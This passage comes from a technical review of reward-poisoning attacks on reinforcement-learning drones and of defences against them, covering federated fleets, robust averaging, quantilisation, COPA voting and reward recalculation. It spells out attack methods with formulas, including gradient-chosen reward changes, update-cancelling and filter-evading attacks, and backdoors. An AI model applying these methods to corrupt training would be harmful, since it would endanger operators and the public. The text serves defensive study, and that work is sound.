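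But the experiments do not measure how easily false rewards could train a drone to give such commands. The policies learned from uncorrupted rewards, and the attacks did not change their weights.

Defences against these attacks do not necessarily help against corrupted rewards either. ARMOR is designed to give the policy accurate information about the drone's state, but a corrupted policy can choose a harmful action even when that information is accurate. ASGARD's monitor learns to restore the policy's intended command. If the policy had learned from false rewards to fly into a wall, the monitor would treat that command as correct and pass it to the motors.

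## What happens when several drones learn together?

Drones can learn as a group in two main ways. A single program can score the whole team, so every drone learns from the same reward. Alternatively, in federated reinforcement learning, each drone trains on its own flights and rewards, and a server combines the resulting changes to their policies. A false team reward reaches every drone at once, while a false reward on one federated drone affects the others only through the policy changes that drone sends to the server.

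### A false team reward

Suppose two drones each search a north field or a south field. The team earns a reward of 2 if they split up and 1 if they search the same field. An attacker who wants to leave the south unwatched could add a bonus of 1.5 when both go north, or a penalty of 1.5 when they split up.

| Drones' choices | True reward | With bonus | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both north | 1 | 2.5 | 1 |
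| One north, one south | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Both south | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the bonus, each drone does better by going north whatever the other does, so both going north is a dominant strategy equilibrium. With the penalty, going north is best only if the other drone also goes north. The drones might then both settle on going south, since neither would gain by switching alone. To rule this out with a margin of 0.5, the attacker would also have to cut the reward to 0 when both go south.

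Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how to install such an equilibrium by altering recorded rewards. In their theory, each agent has its own reward and can see what all the agents did. The attacker can change every agent's rewards and wants the smallest total change. For each agent $i$, the target action must beat every other action $a_i$ by a margin $\iota$, whatever combination of actions $a_{-i}$ the others take:

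$$Q_i\big(s, \pi_i^\dagger(s), a_{-i}\big) \ge Q_i\big(s, a_i, a_{-i}\big) + \iota .$$

The attacker does not need to know the learning algorithm, as long as the agents never choose an action that is worse than another in every case. Many learners also allow for uncertainty in limited data, so the attacker makes the lowest plausible value of the target action exceed the highest plausible value of any alternative. Standard software can still find the smallest effective attack.

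Attacking each agent separately can waste effort. In one of the paper's examples, an agent's first action gives a reward of 3 or 1, depending on what the other agent does, and its second action gives 2 or 0. The first action is always better by 1, so an attacker who wants the agent to choose it doesn't need to change any rewards. But if the recorded rewards are mostly 1 for the first action and 2 for the second, an attacker who ignores the other agent will think the second action has the higher reward and will alter the rewards unnecessarily.

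The attack costs nothing if the target policy is already dominant. In the most expensive cases, the total change is at least

$$N H S\, n A^{n-1} (2b + 2\rho + \iota),$$

where $n$ agents have $A$ actions each, $S$ is the number of states, $H$ the number of steps, and $N$ the number of records of each combination of actions. Rewards lie between $-b$ and $b$, and $\rho$ is the learners' uncertainty about them. With five actions, $A^{n-1}$ is 5 for two agents and about two million for ten, because the target action has to win against every combination of the others' actions. The data set grows just as quickly, however. Dividing the bound by the number of recorded rewards leaves an average change of $(2b + 2\rho + \iota)/A$, which does not depend on the number of agents.

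These results have limited practical relevance because they require so much data. Wu, McMahan and colleagues assume that the records contain every combination of actions in every state at every step, and they prove that no attack can otherwise be guaranteed to work on all learners. Ten drones with five actions each have 9.8 million combinations per state, far more than a flight log could cover. An attacker who needed to fool only one known learner might need less data.

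### From one drone's rewards to the shared policy

*Machine Learning for Wireless Connectivity and Security of Cellular-Connected UAVs* (2018) proposed federated learning as a protection for swarms in which an intruder could alter the data that drones share, because each drone would send only a summary of the changes to its model. But this also hides the rewards from the server, so it cannot recalculate them.

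In each round, every drone starts from the latest shared policy and sends back an update. Fang, Wang and Gong (2025), in *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning*, give the update for a simple policy gradient method as

$$g = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{k=1}^{B} (G_k - c) \sum_{h} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_h^k \mid s_h^k),$$

where $B$ is the number of flights, $G_k$ is the return reported for flight $k$, and $c$ is a constant for comparison. The inner sum is the direction that makes the actions of that flight more probable. If $c$ is 60 and a flight returns 70, the drone moves its weights 10 units in that direction. If an attacker cuts the reported return to 40, the drone moves them 20 units the other way.

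Suppose that one unit changes a particular weight by 0.1. In a fleet of ten, nine honest drones then send an update of +1 for this weight and the corrupted drone sends −2. The server's average is

$$\frac{9 \times 1 + (-2)}{10} = 0.7 .$$

The shared policy still improves, but 30% more slowly. Reversing its direction would require a corrupted update below −9, and therefore a reported return below −30 for a flight that really earned 70.

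The balance can shift later in training, because honest updates usually shrink as the policy gets better. If the corrupted update stays at −2, it cancels the honest updates once each has fallen to about 0.22, and the fleet stops improving. *Multi-Task Federated Reinforcement Learning with Adversaries* (Anwar and Raychowdhury, 2021) describes this kind of cancellation in its experiments.

Anwar and Raychowdhury tested twelve agents, each learning to reach a goal in its own 10-by-10 maze. One agent trained to minimise its return, which is equivalent to reversing the sign of every reward. When it sent a policy with weights of about the same size as the others', the honest agents' success rate fell by roughly half. Sending random weights did almost as much damage, so the reversed goal added little. A more effective attacker estimated what the other agents had contributed and sent the opposite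 to cancel it out, which cut the success rate by 98%. When the attacker multiplied its weights by 11, all three methods cut the success rate by more than 96%. An attacker who can write the update directly can therefore do much more damage than one who can only change rewards. The cancelling attack outperformed the others across the problems tested, which included drone navigation with a neural network, but it falsifies the model, not the rewards.

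### Poisoning one member's rewards

Ma, Etesami and Rathi (2024), in *Reward Poisoning on Federated Reinforcement Learning*, studied an attacker who changes only the rewards of one agent. The agent may belong to the attacker or be an unwitting victim. The attacker sees that agent's experience and the shared policy, but not the other agents' data, and does not know how the environment works. At each local training step, the attacker replaces the list of true rewards $r$ with

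$$\hat r = r - \varepsilon\, \frac{\nabla_r J}{\lVert \nabla_r J \rVert},$$

where $J$ is the learning algorithm's estimate of how well the policy is doing. The gradient shows which rewards influence that estimate most, and the attacker changes those most. The budget $\varepsilon$ limits the square root of the sum of squared changes. With $\varepsilon = 1$, an attacker who spread the change evenly over 100 rewards could alter each by 0.1.

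For algorithms with a value network, such as proximal policy optimisation, the attacker uses two copies of that network. The private copy learns from the true rewards and helps the attacker choose the false ones. The public copy learns from the false rewards, and the server averages it with the other agents' value networks. Because the server overwrites the shared networks after every round, the attacker would lose much of what it had learned without the private copy.

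The tests used simulated control tasks, including CartPole, LunarLander, Hopper and HalfCheetah, not drones. Agents trained for 200 rounds of five local steps each, and the server took a plain average. With $\varepsilon = 1$, a single corrupted agent clearly reduced the shared policy's return in groups of up to three or four agents, including the corrupted one. With the simpler policy gradient method, the attack failed in a group of five. With $\varepsilon = 100$, one corrupted agent could harm a group of 100. On CartPole, the attack with $\varepsilon = 1$ also worked in groups of up to 100 if a quarter of the agents were corrupted.

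A large fleet therefore dilutes small changes to one drone's rewards, but it may not dilute large ones. The paper's theory also suggests this, although it covers only a single attack in the last round. It predicts that a higher learning rate strengthens the attack, whereas Anwar and Raychowdhury found that it weakened theirs. These results are compatible because the attacks work differently. In the first, a higher learning rate makes the poisoned agent take larger steps in the wrong direction. In Anwar and Raychowdhury's, the attacker writes its own update, so a higher learning rate enlarges only the honest agents' steps.

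Ma, Etesami and Rathi also tried a defence in which the server runs each submitted policy for ten episodes and gives better policies more weight. It reduced the damage on CartPole, Hopper and Walker2d but failed on HalfCheetah. The test was severe because one of the group's two agents was corrupted. The weighting formula may also have contributed to the failure, because it divides each policy's average reward by the sum for all policies, and early HalfCheetah policies can earn negative rewards. For example, rewards of 100 and −50 would produce weights of 2 and −1.

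This defence depends on the server measuring the rewards itself. *From Static to Adaptive Defense* (2025) describes a drone swarm that learns to protect its network against denial-of-service attacks and gives more weight to updates from drones with higher rewards. If such a system relied on the drones' own reports, an attacker could use a bonus to gain influence. For example, if nine drones reported returns of 70 and a corrupted one reported 630, weights proportional to returns would give the corrupted drone half of the total weight in the combined update.

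### Why robust averaging works, and when it fails

Engineers call a member of a network Byzantine if it may send arbitrary or deliberately misleading messages. A server can limit the influence of such members by combining updates with a rule that resists outliers instead of averaging them. Suppose nine honest drones send updates of 0.6, 0.7 and so on up to 1.4 for one weight, and a corrupted drone sends −2. The average is 0.7, but the median is 0.95, close to the honest drones' average of 1. A trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest values also gives 0.95. The median and trimmed mean would stay the same even if the corrupted drone sent −2,000.

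Sending 0.6 would not change either result, though, and it lies within the honest range. A corrupted drone can therefore pull the shared policy slightly in a chosen direction without standing out, and it can do this in every round and for thousands of weights. An update that comes from slightly altered rewards may look ordinary even if nobody tries to disguise it, because the drone produced it by the normal training procedure.

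Fan, Ma and colleagues (2021) developed a stricter rule, FedPG-BR, in *Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee*. The server compares the direction and size of each whole update with the median, averages those that are close, and adds an update from its own training. Fang and colleagues then designed an attack on such rules. The attacker turns the combined update as far as possible from the direction of the honest update, rather than making it larger, and then adjusts the size of the false updates to get them past the filter.

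In the main tests by Fang and colleagues, 9 of 30 agents were malicious. With the median rule, the return on LunarLander dropped from 219.3 to −33.3. With FedPG-BR, the return on CartPole dropped from 500 to 101.4, or to 242.6 when the attacker could not see the honest updates. The attackers wrote their own updates, and the tests deliberately left out reward manipulation, which Fang and colleagues consider often impractical. The results show that the filters have gaps, but not that an attacker could exploit them through rewards alone.

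The proposed defence divides the agents into groups that each train a separate policy. After training, the system chooses each action by a vote among the policies, or by a type of median if the commands are continuous. With five groups, CartPole's return stayed at 500 under the attack. In principle, the grouping also protects against false rewards, because a corrupted agent can affect only its own group, whatever method the attacker uses.

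The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than these results. If all five groups would have chosen the same action, the guarantee covers at most two malicious agents, not nine. For continuous commands, two malicious agents could shift the combined command by up to six times the largest difference between it and any one group's command before the attack. If that difference were 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, the combined command could move by up to 0.6. The test results must therefore depend on the filters inside the groups as well as on the vote.

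Ganesh and colleagues (2024) proved in *Global Convergence Guarantees for Federated Policy Gradient Methods with Adversaries* that a group can still converge when fewer than half of its $N$ agents are adversarial. If $f$ agents are adversarial, the amount of experience required is proportional to $1 + f^2/N$. In a group of 100, 10 adversarial agents would double the experience required, and 30 would raise it tenfold.

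A filter may also reject an honest drone's update because that drone trained in different conditions. If eight drones train in calm air and one in a gusty valley, the valley drone's update may be the most unusual. Rejecting it keeps the shared policy from learning about gusts. A more tolerant filter would accept it, but would also make it easier for a real attacker's updates to pass. Fang and colleagues simulated different conditions by adding small random errors to the agents' rewards. Their attack still defeated FedPG-BR, while the grouped policies withstood it. This was a mild test, because random errors average out over many flights, whereas the difference between calm and gusty air does not.

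### What researchers have tested on drone swarms

Drones with weak processors and small batteries can use federated reinforcement learning to decide whether to process a task on board or offload it to another computer. Islam, Badsha and colleagues (2023) attacked such drones in *A Triggerless Backdoor Attack and Defense Mechanism for Intelligent Task Offloading*. "Triggerless" usually means that the attacker can activate the backdoor without adding anything to the observations. In simulation, the attack degraded the offloading policy's performance. The researchers also proposed lightweight defences.

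The paper's abstract describes a backdoor in the policy but does not specify whether the attacker alters rewards, so it is weak evidence about reward poisoning. The corrupted policy also does not steer the aircraft, although bad offloading could affect a mission indirectly, for example by draining the battery or delaying the result of an obstacle check.

In *Byzantine-resilient UAV swarm federated reinforcement learning for low-altitude economy*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied a setting closer to actual drone flight. Their simulated drones learned to cooperate in a round-up task while compromised members sent misleading information. The system filtered and combined the drones' updates at several levels, and the swarm remained effective even under severe attacks. The abstract describes the threat as false information sent during learning and does not mention corrupted rewards.

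*Hierarchical Federated Graph Attention Networks for Scalable and Resilient UAV Collision Avoidance* (2025) reports collision rates, a more direct measure of safety. Compromised drones sent poisoned gradients and false positions. With plain averaging, the collision rate rose above 40%, but with robust combination within regions, it stayed at or below 6%, and 89.1% of missions succeeded. These attackers did not falsify rewards either. Because they also sent false positions, the collision rates do not isolate the effect of the poisoned gradients.

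*Selfish Cooperation Towards Low-Altitude Economy* (Yang, Lyu and Jamalipour, 2026) simulates competing companies whose drones provide computing and communications to people on the ground. Each company learns how to divide its resources, and a satellite filters out faulty or malicious updates before combining the rest. The companies also bid for customers, and a company that delivers slower service than it promised loses the bonus for winning, which makes it harder to earn reward through false promises. However, the learned policies allocate resources and do not control flight.

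*When Agentic AI Meets Integrated Sensing and Communication* (2026) describes a system that sorts drones into clusters, so that a compromised drone mainly affects its own cluster, and records every update in a tamper-evident ledger. The ledger can prove that nobody changed an update after the drone sent it, but not that the drone learned from uncorrupted rewards.

Comparing updates is harder in swarms without a central server. *TASER* (2026), which deals with backdoors in federated learning generally, points out that each drone communicates with only a few neighbours, has little spare computing power, and often loses and gains links. This makes it hard to tell what a normal update looks like or which neighbours to trust. Instead of comparing updates, *TASER* proposes removing the backdoor from the model itself. Honest drones may also lose their independence. In *Defending Consensus-Based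 Cooperative Sensing Against Conformity-Driven Byzantine Attacks* (2026), which concerns shared sensing and not learning, malicious drones draw honest neighbours into a false consensus, and methods that assume independent errors then fail.

Drones that exchange updates with only a few neighbours also lose the protection of a large fleet. If an attacker controls one drone in a hundred, 1% of the updates a central server receives come from the attacker. For a drone with three neighbours, one of them corrupted, the share is a third.

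## Can a learner tolerate corrupted rewards?

If every reward may be false and a learner has no other information, it cannot recover the true goal. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues proved this in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) by pairing every task with a version whose true rewards are inverted. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the drone in the two-route example sees 1.0 a step on the approved route and 0.9 on the detour. These numbers may be true, or somebody may have inverted them, so that the true rewards are 0 and 0.1. The drone sees the same numbers in both cases, so it behaves the same in both. Over 10 steps, the approved route's true return is 10 if the numbers are true and 0 if they are inverted, while the detour's is 9 or 1. Whatever the drone does, its true returns in the two cases add up to 10, so it cannot do better in one without doing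 equally worse in the other.

If any true reward and any corruption are possible, every policy's worst-case regret, measured in true rewards, is at least half that of the worst policy. Everitt and colleagues conclude that no agent can then outperform a random one. The proof does not depend on the cause of the corruption, so it applies to faulty sensors as well as attackers. To do better, a learner needs additional information about which rewards are false, how false they are, or what the attacker wants.

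### Cross-checking rewards

Everitt and colleagues first assumed that the designers can guarantee correct rewards in some states, and that at most $q$ of the remaining states have incorrect rewards. This assumption alone is not enough. An ordinary learner goes to the state with the highest observed reward, which may be corrupt. A more careful learner, which treats rewards only as evidence about the true goal, can fail just as badly because it cannot tell which states are corrupt. In the worst case with 100 risky states, both learners lose 0.99 per step, where the maximum possible loss is 1.

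The learner sees a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it cannot check that reward against another observation. Everitt and colleagues proved that it can recover all the true rewards if it can also observe each state's reward from elsewhere, either from one safe state or from more than $2q$ states, where $q$ is the maximum number of corrupt states. In the second case, at most $q$ of the observations are false, so the majority must be right. If at most one state is corrupt, three observations are enough.

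For a drone, the safe state might be the workshop, where engineers score recorded flights by hand. This extra scoring takes time, but it need not make the final policy worse. The reports have to be independent, however, because an attacker who edits the rewards after the drone has stored them can falsify all three reports at once. Everitt and colleagues proved their result mathematically but did not test it on a control task.

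### Aiming for good instead of best

Where cross-checking is impossible, the learner can protect itself by being less ambitious. A quantilising agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$, picks one at random and stays there. An attacker who corrupts a few states can make them look like the best ones, but they will still be a small part of a long list. If $q$ of the $|S|$ states are corrupt and $\delta$ is $1-\sqrt{q/|S|}$, the average loss per step is at most

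$$1-\left(1-\sqrt{q/|S|}\right)^2 .$$

The bound is 0.06 if 0.1% of states are corrupt, 0.19 for 1% and 0.53 for 10%. It assumes that high rewards are common and that the agent can stay wherever it likes, which a hovering drone might manage but a racing drone could not. The agent's caution also reduces its reward when nobody has tampered with anything. With protection against 1% corruption, it accepts any reward above 0.9 and may give up a tenth of what it could have earned.

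Everitt and colleagues tried this on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, the goal tiles were worth 0.9, and the other tiles were worth 0.1. With four goal tiles, ordinary Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile and averaged a true reward of 0.01. Quantilising agents averaged between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on $\delta$. With one goal tile, they averaged 0.05 to 0.38, since a random choice was then much more likely to land on the corrupt tile. Everitt and colleagues describe another version, for tasks in which the agent has to keep moving, as unsuitable for practical use. They did not test either version on continuous control.

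### Working backwards from the attack

Banihashem and colleagues' defence assumes a white-box attacker who makes the smallest change to the rewards, measured by the sum of squares, that gives the target policy a lead of $\varepsilon$. The defender sees only the poisoned rewards.

In the two-route example, the true returns are 10 for the approved route and 9 for the detour, and the attacker wants the detour to lead by 0.5. The smallest change by this measure is the two-sided design, which lowers the approved route's reported return to 9.25 and raises the detour's to 9.75.

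The defender first identifies the target policy, which is the best policy for the reported rewards, in this case the detour. The defender then checks whether any alternative trails it by exactly the attack margin. The approved route does, which suggests tampering, because an attacker who minimises the change to the rewards stops as soon as the detour is 0.5 ahead. If the detour had led by 0.8, such an attacker would have had no reason to change the rewards, and the defender could have trusted them. The detour could lead by exactly 0.5 without an attack, but that would be a coincidence.

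Next, the defender works out which true rewards could have led to the reported ones. If the attacker changed every reward by $x$, the true returns are $9.25 + 10x$ for the approved route and $9.75 - 10x$ for the detour. The defender does not know $x$, which could be zero or any positive number, and so looks for the policy with the best worst case. If the drone takes the approved route on a share $p$ of its flights, its true average return is

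$$p\,(9.25+10x) + (1-p)(9.75-10x) = 9.75 - 0.5p + 10x\,(2p-1).$$

If $p$ is below one half, the last term is negative and a large enough $x$ makes the return arbitrarily low. If $p$ is one half or more, the worst case is $x = 0$, where the return is $9.75 - 0.5p$. This is highest at $p = 0.5$, so the drone should choose between the routes by tossing a coin. Its average return is then 9.5 whatever the attacker did. An undefended drone would always take the detour and earn 9, so the defence recovers half of the loss.

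The same reasoning works in tasks with many states. Let $\psi^\dagger$ list how often the target policy takes each action in each state, and let $\psi^{s,a}$ be the same list for a policy that departs from the target only by taking action $a$ in state $s$. If $\hat R$ is the poisoned reward and $\Theta$ is the set of departures that trail by exactly $\varepsilon$, the possible true rewards are

$$R = \hat R + \sum_{(s,a)\in\Theta} \alpha_{s,a}\left(\psi^{s,a} - \psi^\dagger\right), \qquad \alpha_{s,a} \ge 0 .$$

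Each term restores reward to actions the departure takes more often than the target and removes reward from actions the target takes more often. The defender picks the policy with the highest reported score among those that resemble each suspicious departure at least as much as they resemble the target. In the two-route example, that condition is $p \ge 0.5$. Standard software can solve the problem efficiently because it is linear.

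### What the defence guarantees

The defence policy's true score is at least as high as its score on the poisoned rewards, so the developers know the least they will get even though they never see a true reward. The target policy has no such guarantee. In the example, the detour's reported score is 9.75, but its true score is 9.

Banihashem and colleagues also bound the loss compared with the best policy. Let $L^\dagger$ be the loss from following the target policy, $L_D$ the loss from following the defence policy, and $d$ the amount by which the defence policy trails the target on the reported rewards. If actions do not affect which states come next, then

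$$L_D \le \max\left(d,\; \tfrac{1}{2}(L^\dagger + \varepsilon) + d - \varepsilon\right).$$

If each route is treated as a single action, $L^\dagger = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $d = 0.25$, so the bound is 0.5, which equals the drone's loss when it picks a route by coin toss. The bound weakens as actions have more effect on later states, and in flight they always have some. For some tasks there is no bound, and the defence can then perform worse than the attacker's own policy.

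The defence policy scored 0.03 on the four-state chain described earlier, between the target policy's true score of −0.42 and the best policy's 0.34. The defence also improved the score in a nine-state navigation task and an 18-state grid, as long as the defender did not underestimate the margin.

### When the assumed margin is wrong

A defender seldom knows the attacker's margin and has to assume an upper limit for it. A limit that is too high does no harm if an attack has taken place, because the defender can work out the real margin from the smallest lead in the reported rewards. If the limit is too low, say 0.3 in the two-route example, the defender concludes that a lead of 0.5 is too large for an attacker to have caused. The drone then takes the detour every time, as it would with no defence.

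This is a reason to set the limit high, but a high limit lowers the defender's earnings when the rewards are uncorrupted. The approved route then earns 10 and the other route 9. A defender with a limit of 2 cannot rule out that an attacker created this difference, so it chooses a route by coin toss and earns 9.5 on average. With a limit of 0.5, the same defender would trust the rewards, take the approved route and earn 10.

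Attackers who know the limit can exceed it. To raise the margin from 0.5 to 1, they would have to change each reward by 0.1 instead of 0.075, a modest increase that would defeat the defence. Banihashem and colleagues acknowledge that a strategic attacker would take the defender's choice into account.

The defence also depends on detecting leads of exactly $\varepsilon$, and noise makes them inexact. When Banihashem and colleagues added random errors to the poisoned rewards, the defence still did better than no defence, but its score fell because it missed some of the suspicious departures. A looser tolerance helped with noisy rewards but could wrongly flag actions as suspicious when there was no noise.

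These are serious restrictions for a drone. The defender needs uncorrupted information about how the environment responds to actions, a finite table of states and actions, and an attacker who makes the smallest change to the rewards that achieves the attack's goal. Many of the attacks described earlier, including most backdoors, don't minimise the change. Banihashem and colleagues left neural networks to future work and did not test continuous control.

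### A limit on the total corruption

A defender needs no assumptions about the attacker's aims if the total change to the rewards is at most $C$. Researchers have designed learners for a closely related setting, in which an attacker may corrupt a limited number of episodes in any way. The basic idea is to keep testing an option until the observed difference between it and the alternatives is too large for the attacker to have caused.

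Suppose the approved route returns 10 and the detour appears to return 9. If the drone has flown the detour $n$ times, its average return for that route is wrong by at most $C/n$. With $C = 2{,}000$, it takes 2,000 detour flights to rule out that the detour is better. A cautious learner therefore makes all 2,000 flights, and loses 1 on each if nobody has tampered with the rewards.

Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose instead that the detour really returns 11, and an attacker subtracts 2 each time the drone flies it. The learner again sees 10 for the approved route and 9 for the detour, so it behaves exactly as it would if those were the true returns. If it gives up on the detour after fewer than $C/2 = 1{,}000$ flights, the attacker never runs out of budget, and the learner loses 1 on almost every flight for the rest of training. To withstand this attack, the learner has to fly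 the detour at least 1,000 times even when the detour really returns 9, which loses 1,000 in total. This loss grows in proportion to $C$, and the learner incurs it whether or not anyone attacks.

A loss of 2,000 is negligible over a million flights worth 10 each. The loss would be much larger in a task with many states, because the learner would have to repeat these tests for every doubtful action, and some tests would crash the drone. The learner also has to know $C$, or at least an upper limit on it, before it starts, and there is no such limit when an attacker controls the reward code.

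### Voting among separately trained policies

A learner trained on recorded flights cannot repeat a flight to check what was recorded. In *COPA*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2022) cite a proof that tolerating poisoned data is strictly harder in this setting than in live training. They also note that earlier theoretical guarantees depended on restrictive assumptions, such as tasks that are linear in a fixed list of features. Their method, COPA, works with any algorithm that learns from recorded data and chooses from a finite list of actions.

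COPA divides the recorded flights into groups, for example 50, and trains a separate policy on each group. In every state, the 50 policies vote on the action. An altered flight can affect only the policy trained on its group, so an attacker who alters $K$ flights without moving them to other groups changes at most $K$ votes. If 35 policies vote to brake and 15 to accelerate, nine changed votes leave the result at 26 to 24, and the drone still brakes. COPA can calculate this margin for each state the drone encounters, which lets the developers certify that the action would have been the same without the attack. The grouped policies for federated fleets use the same idea.

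The certificate covers any change to a flight, but it works better against false rewards than against replaced flights. Replacing a flight can remove it from one group and add a different flight to another, which affects two votes. In the experiments, the software assigned flights to groups using only the recorded states, so changing only a flight's rewards would have left it in the same group and affected only one vote.

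Wu and colleagues tested COPA on two Atari games and a motorway driving simulator. In one variant, the policies vote on the last few states together, which helps if the right action rarely changes from one moment to the next. The table gives average returns without an attack for 50 policies trained by deep Q-learning. The last column shows how many changed votes the system could tolerate, averaged over time, when the policies voted only on the current state.

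| Task | Single ordinary policy | Vote on current state | Vote on last four states | Changed votes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway (game) | 12.00 | 10.95 | 11.65 | 16.8 |
| Breakout (game) | 97.60 | 60.25 | 14.95 | 2.1 |
| Highway (simulated driving) | 28.90 | 29.05 | 13.43 | 7.2 |

The loss in performance from voting ranged from zero in Highway to about 38% in Breakout, although the Breakout figure is uncertain because the scores varied so much. Voting on several states at once halved the return in Highway, where a driver has to react quickly. A drone avoiding obstacles would probably have the same problem.

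Even in the best-protected states, COPA could tolerate changes to only about 0.02% of the flights recorded for Freeway and 0.01% for Breakout. The certificate depends on how many flights are altered, regardless of how much each one changes. It therefore offers protection against an attacker who completely rewrites one flight, but not against one who slightly changes every flight. It also guarantees only that the action stays the same, which is of little use if the policy trained on clean data would have crashed. Wu and colleagues therefore also calculated a lower bound on the return by following every sequence of actions an attacker could cause, but this required short episodes and an environment without randomness.

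Running 50 networks takes time. A version of COPA that chooses how many recent states to include needed 79 seconds for an episode of Freeway, compared with 2.5 seconds for an ordinary policy. COPA also does not work with continuous commands in its present form, because 50 policies would hardly ever vote for exactly the same thrust.

### Training in several environments

Instead of dividing the data, developers can train in several simulators and hope that the attacker cannot reach them all. Bouhaddi and Adi, in *Multi-Environment Training Against Reward Poisoning Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed this in 2023. Their agent learns Q-values in each environment $i$, averages them with weights $\mu_i$, and takes the action with the highest result:

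$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \sum_i \mu_i\, Q_i(s,a).$$

Suppose the pursuit drone trains in five equally weighted simulators, and in each one flying straight is worth 70 and turning left 68. An attacker who controls one simulator has to raise the value of turning left there by more than 10 to change the decision, compared with more than 2 if the drone trained in that simulator alone. Averaging makes the required change five times as large but does not prevent the attack. If the drone used the median of the five values instead, corrupting one simulator would not change the result, as with the robust averaging rules for drone fleets.

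The method also tests for tampering by comparing how much the observed rewards vary between environments with how much honest rewards should vary. It raises an alarm if the ratio is too high. This test would miss some simple attacks. Adding the same bonus in every environment leaves the variance unchanged. If the honest rewards in three environments are 9, 10 and 11, changing the 11 to 10 reduces the variance from 1 to 0.33. The test also needs the expected honest reward for each environment, and developers who knew those values could compare them with the observed rewards directly.

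At least some of the environments have to remain uncorrupted, so five copies of one malicious simulator would offer no protection. The paper's introduction mentions experimental results, but the paper contains none, so we don't know how much is lost by using the method when there is no attack, or how well it performs on continuous control.

### Learning how the attacker behaves

Banihashem and colleagues' defence depends on a good guess about the margin, and a defender who faces repeated attacks can learn to guess better. *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning* (Nika, Singla and Radanovic, 2023) describes this as a game with many rounds. In each round, the attacker picks a margin and poisons the rewards, and the defender picks an assumed margin and computes a defence policy. The defender then learns the policy's true score and becomes more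 likely to choose margins that have scored well. The attacker has no budget limit, sees how the defender chooses, and also adapts.

After $T$ rounds with $D$ possible margins, the defender has lost at most an amount of order

$$\sqrt{T D \ln D}$$

compared with always using the single best margin. For 10,000 rounds and 20 margins, this is about 770, or less than 0.08 per round on a scale from 0 to 1, leaving constants aside. A defender who ignored the poisoned rewards and learned from the scores alone would have to choose among policies instead of margins. Even the nine-state navigation task has 512 policies, which raises the figure to about 5,700. In tests on that task, the loss of an undefended learner and of one that always assumed a margin of 0.5 kept growing in proportion to the number of rounds. The loss of the adaptive defender levelled off. The learner that relied on scores alone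 began to improve only very late.

Nika and colleagues proved that no defender can guarantee much slower growth in the loss if the true rewards may change arbitrarily from round to round. If the true rewards vary only at random, and the defender sees both them and the attacker's strategy after each round, the loss can grow as slowly as $\log T$ against an attacker who keeps the same margin.

These guarantees compare the defender with the best margin, not with the best policy, so the defender may still lose a lot to the attack itself. Without an attack, it also loses something while trying unsuitable margins, whereas an undefended learner would lose nothing. The true scores have to come from a source the attacker can't reach. A drone team could get them from a clean simulator, but it could then train the drone in that simulator instead. The method makes more sense if true scores are scarce,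 such as when they come from a supervised test flight after each round of training. All the experiments used small tasks with finite tables, not continuous control.

### Adaptive attackers, adaptive policies and simple filters

Adaptive attackers are also a problem for certificates like COPA's, which assume that the attacker alters the data before training starts. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Park, Fazel and Dvijotham study certificates against attackers who adjust the poisoned data as they watch the learning process. They focus mainly on models trained on feedback from untrusted users rather than on control.

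*Can In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses a risk that drones like Swift do not face. In-context learners have fixed weights but adjust their behaviour in response to recent rewards, so a drone with such a policy would remain vulnerable to false rewards after take-off. The paper develops a way to train these networks to discount corrupted rewards. The method requires developers to keep the original training free from tampering.

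In *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS*, Tashman and Cherkaoui (2026) consider most existing defences too slow or too demanding for practical use and propose a much simpler one. It clips rewards to a limited range and filters out those that look statistically unusual. They tested it in simulation on soft actor-critic, an algorithm for continuous actions, and report that it preserved performance under attack. However, the agent controlled the signals of a wireless network, not a vehicle.

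Filters of this type assume that honest rewards are typical, so they suit some tasks better than others. The pursuit drone described at the beginning might receive −1 thirty times and then +100 for catching its target. The +100 is more than five standard deviations from that flight's average, so a filter that discarded everything beyond three would remove the only reward the drone gets for completing its task. The two-sided attack on the approved route, which changes each reward by 0.075, would probably get through the same filter.

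## How can tampering be detected?

The earliest evidence of tampering appears during training. A separate program can record the drone's state and command at every step and calculate the correct reward, $R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$, with a clean copy of the reward code. It then subtracts the result from the reward $r_t$ that the learner used:

$$e_t = r_t - R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}).$$

In a simulator, recalculating an unaltered reward gives the same value, apart from rounding. Recalculation would therefore expose even the two-sided attack in the two-route example at the first altered step, although that attack changes each reward by only 0.075.

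Rewards that depend on real sensors are harder to check. Suppose differences not caused by tampering vary at random with a standard deviation of 0.05. A change of 0.075 in one reward would not stand out. Averaging over 100 steps on the same route reduces the random error to about 0.005, and 0.075 is 15 times that. The program has to average each route separately because the attack lowers rewards on one and raises them on the other, so the changes could cancel out in a combined average.

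Recalculation would expose any attack that edits rewards after the simulator has produced them, including most of the backdoors described earlier. Adversarial Inception passes a range check, but its false rewards usually differ from the correct ones. It leaves other traces too. Rathbun and colleagues found that it replaced the recorded action in about half of the steps it poisoned, and in about 87% by the end of training on the network defence task. It also slowed training because the attacker was training a network of its own. On Q\*bert, training ran at 730 steps a second, compared with 1,038 under SleeperNets. A team that knew its normal training speed might notice the slowdown, although the attacker could reduce it by running that network in parallel.

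Comparing the original rewards with recalculated ones doesn't reveal tampering if the same corruption affects both. If an intruder has altered the reward code and the supposedly clean copy comes from the same repository, the rewards will match. They will also match if the simulator puts a gate half a metre out of place, because the recorded states are then wrong too. Recalculation also doesn't help against the Daze attack, which leaves the rewards correct.

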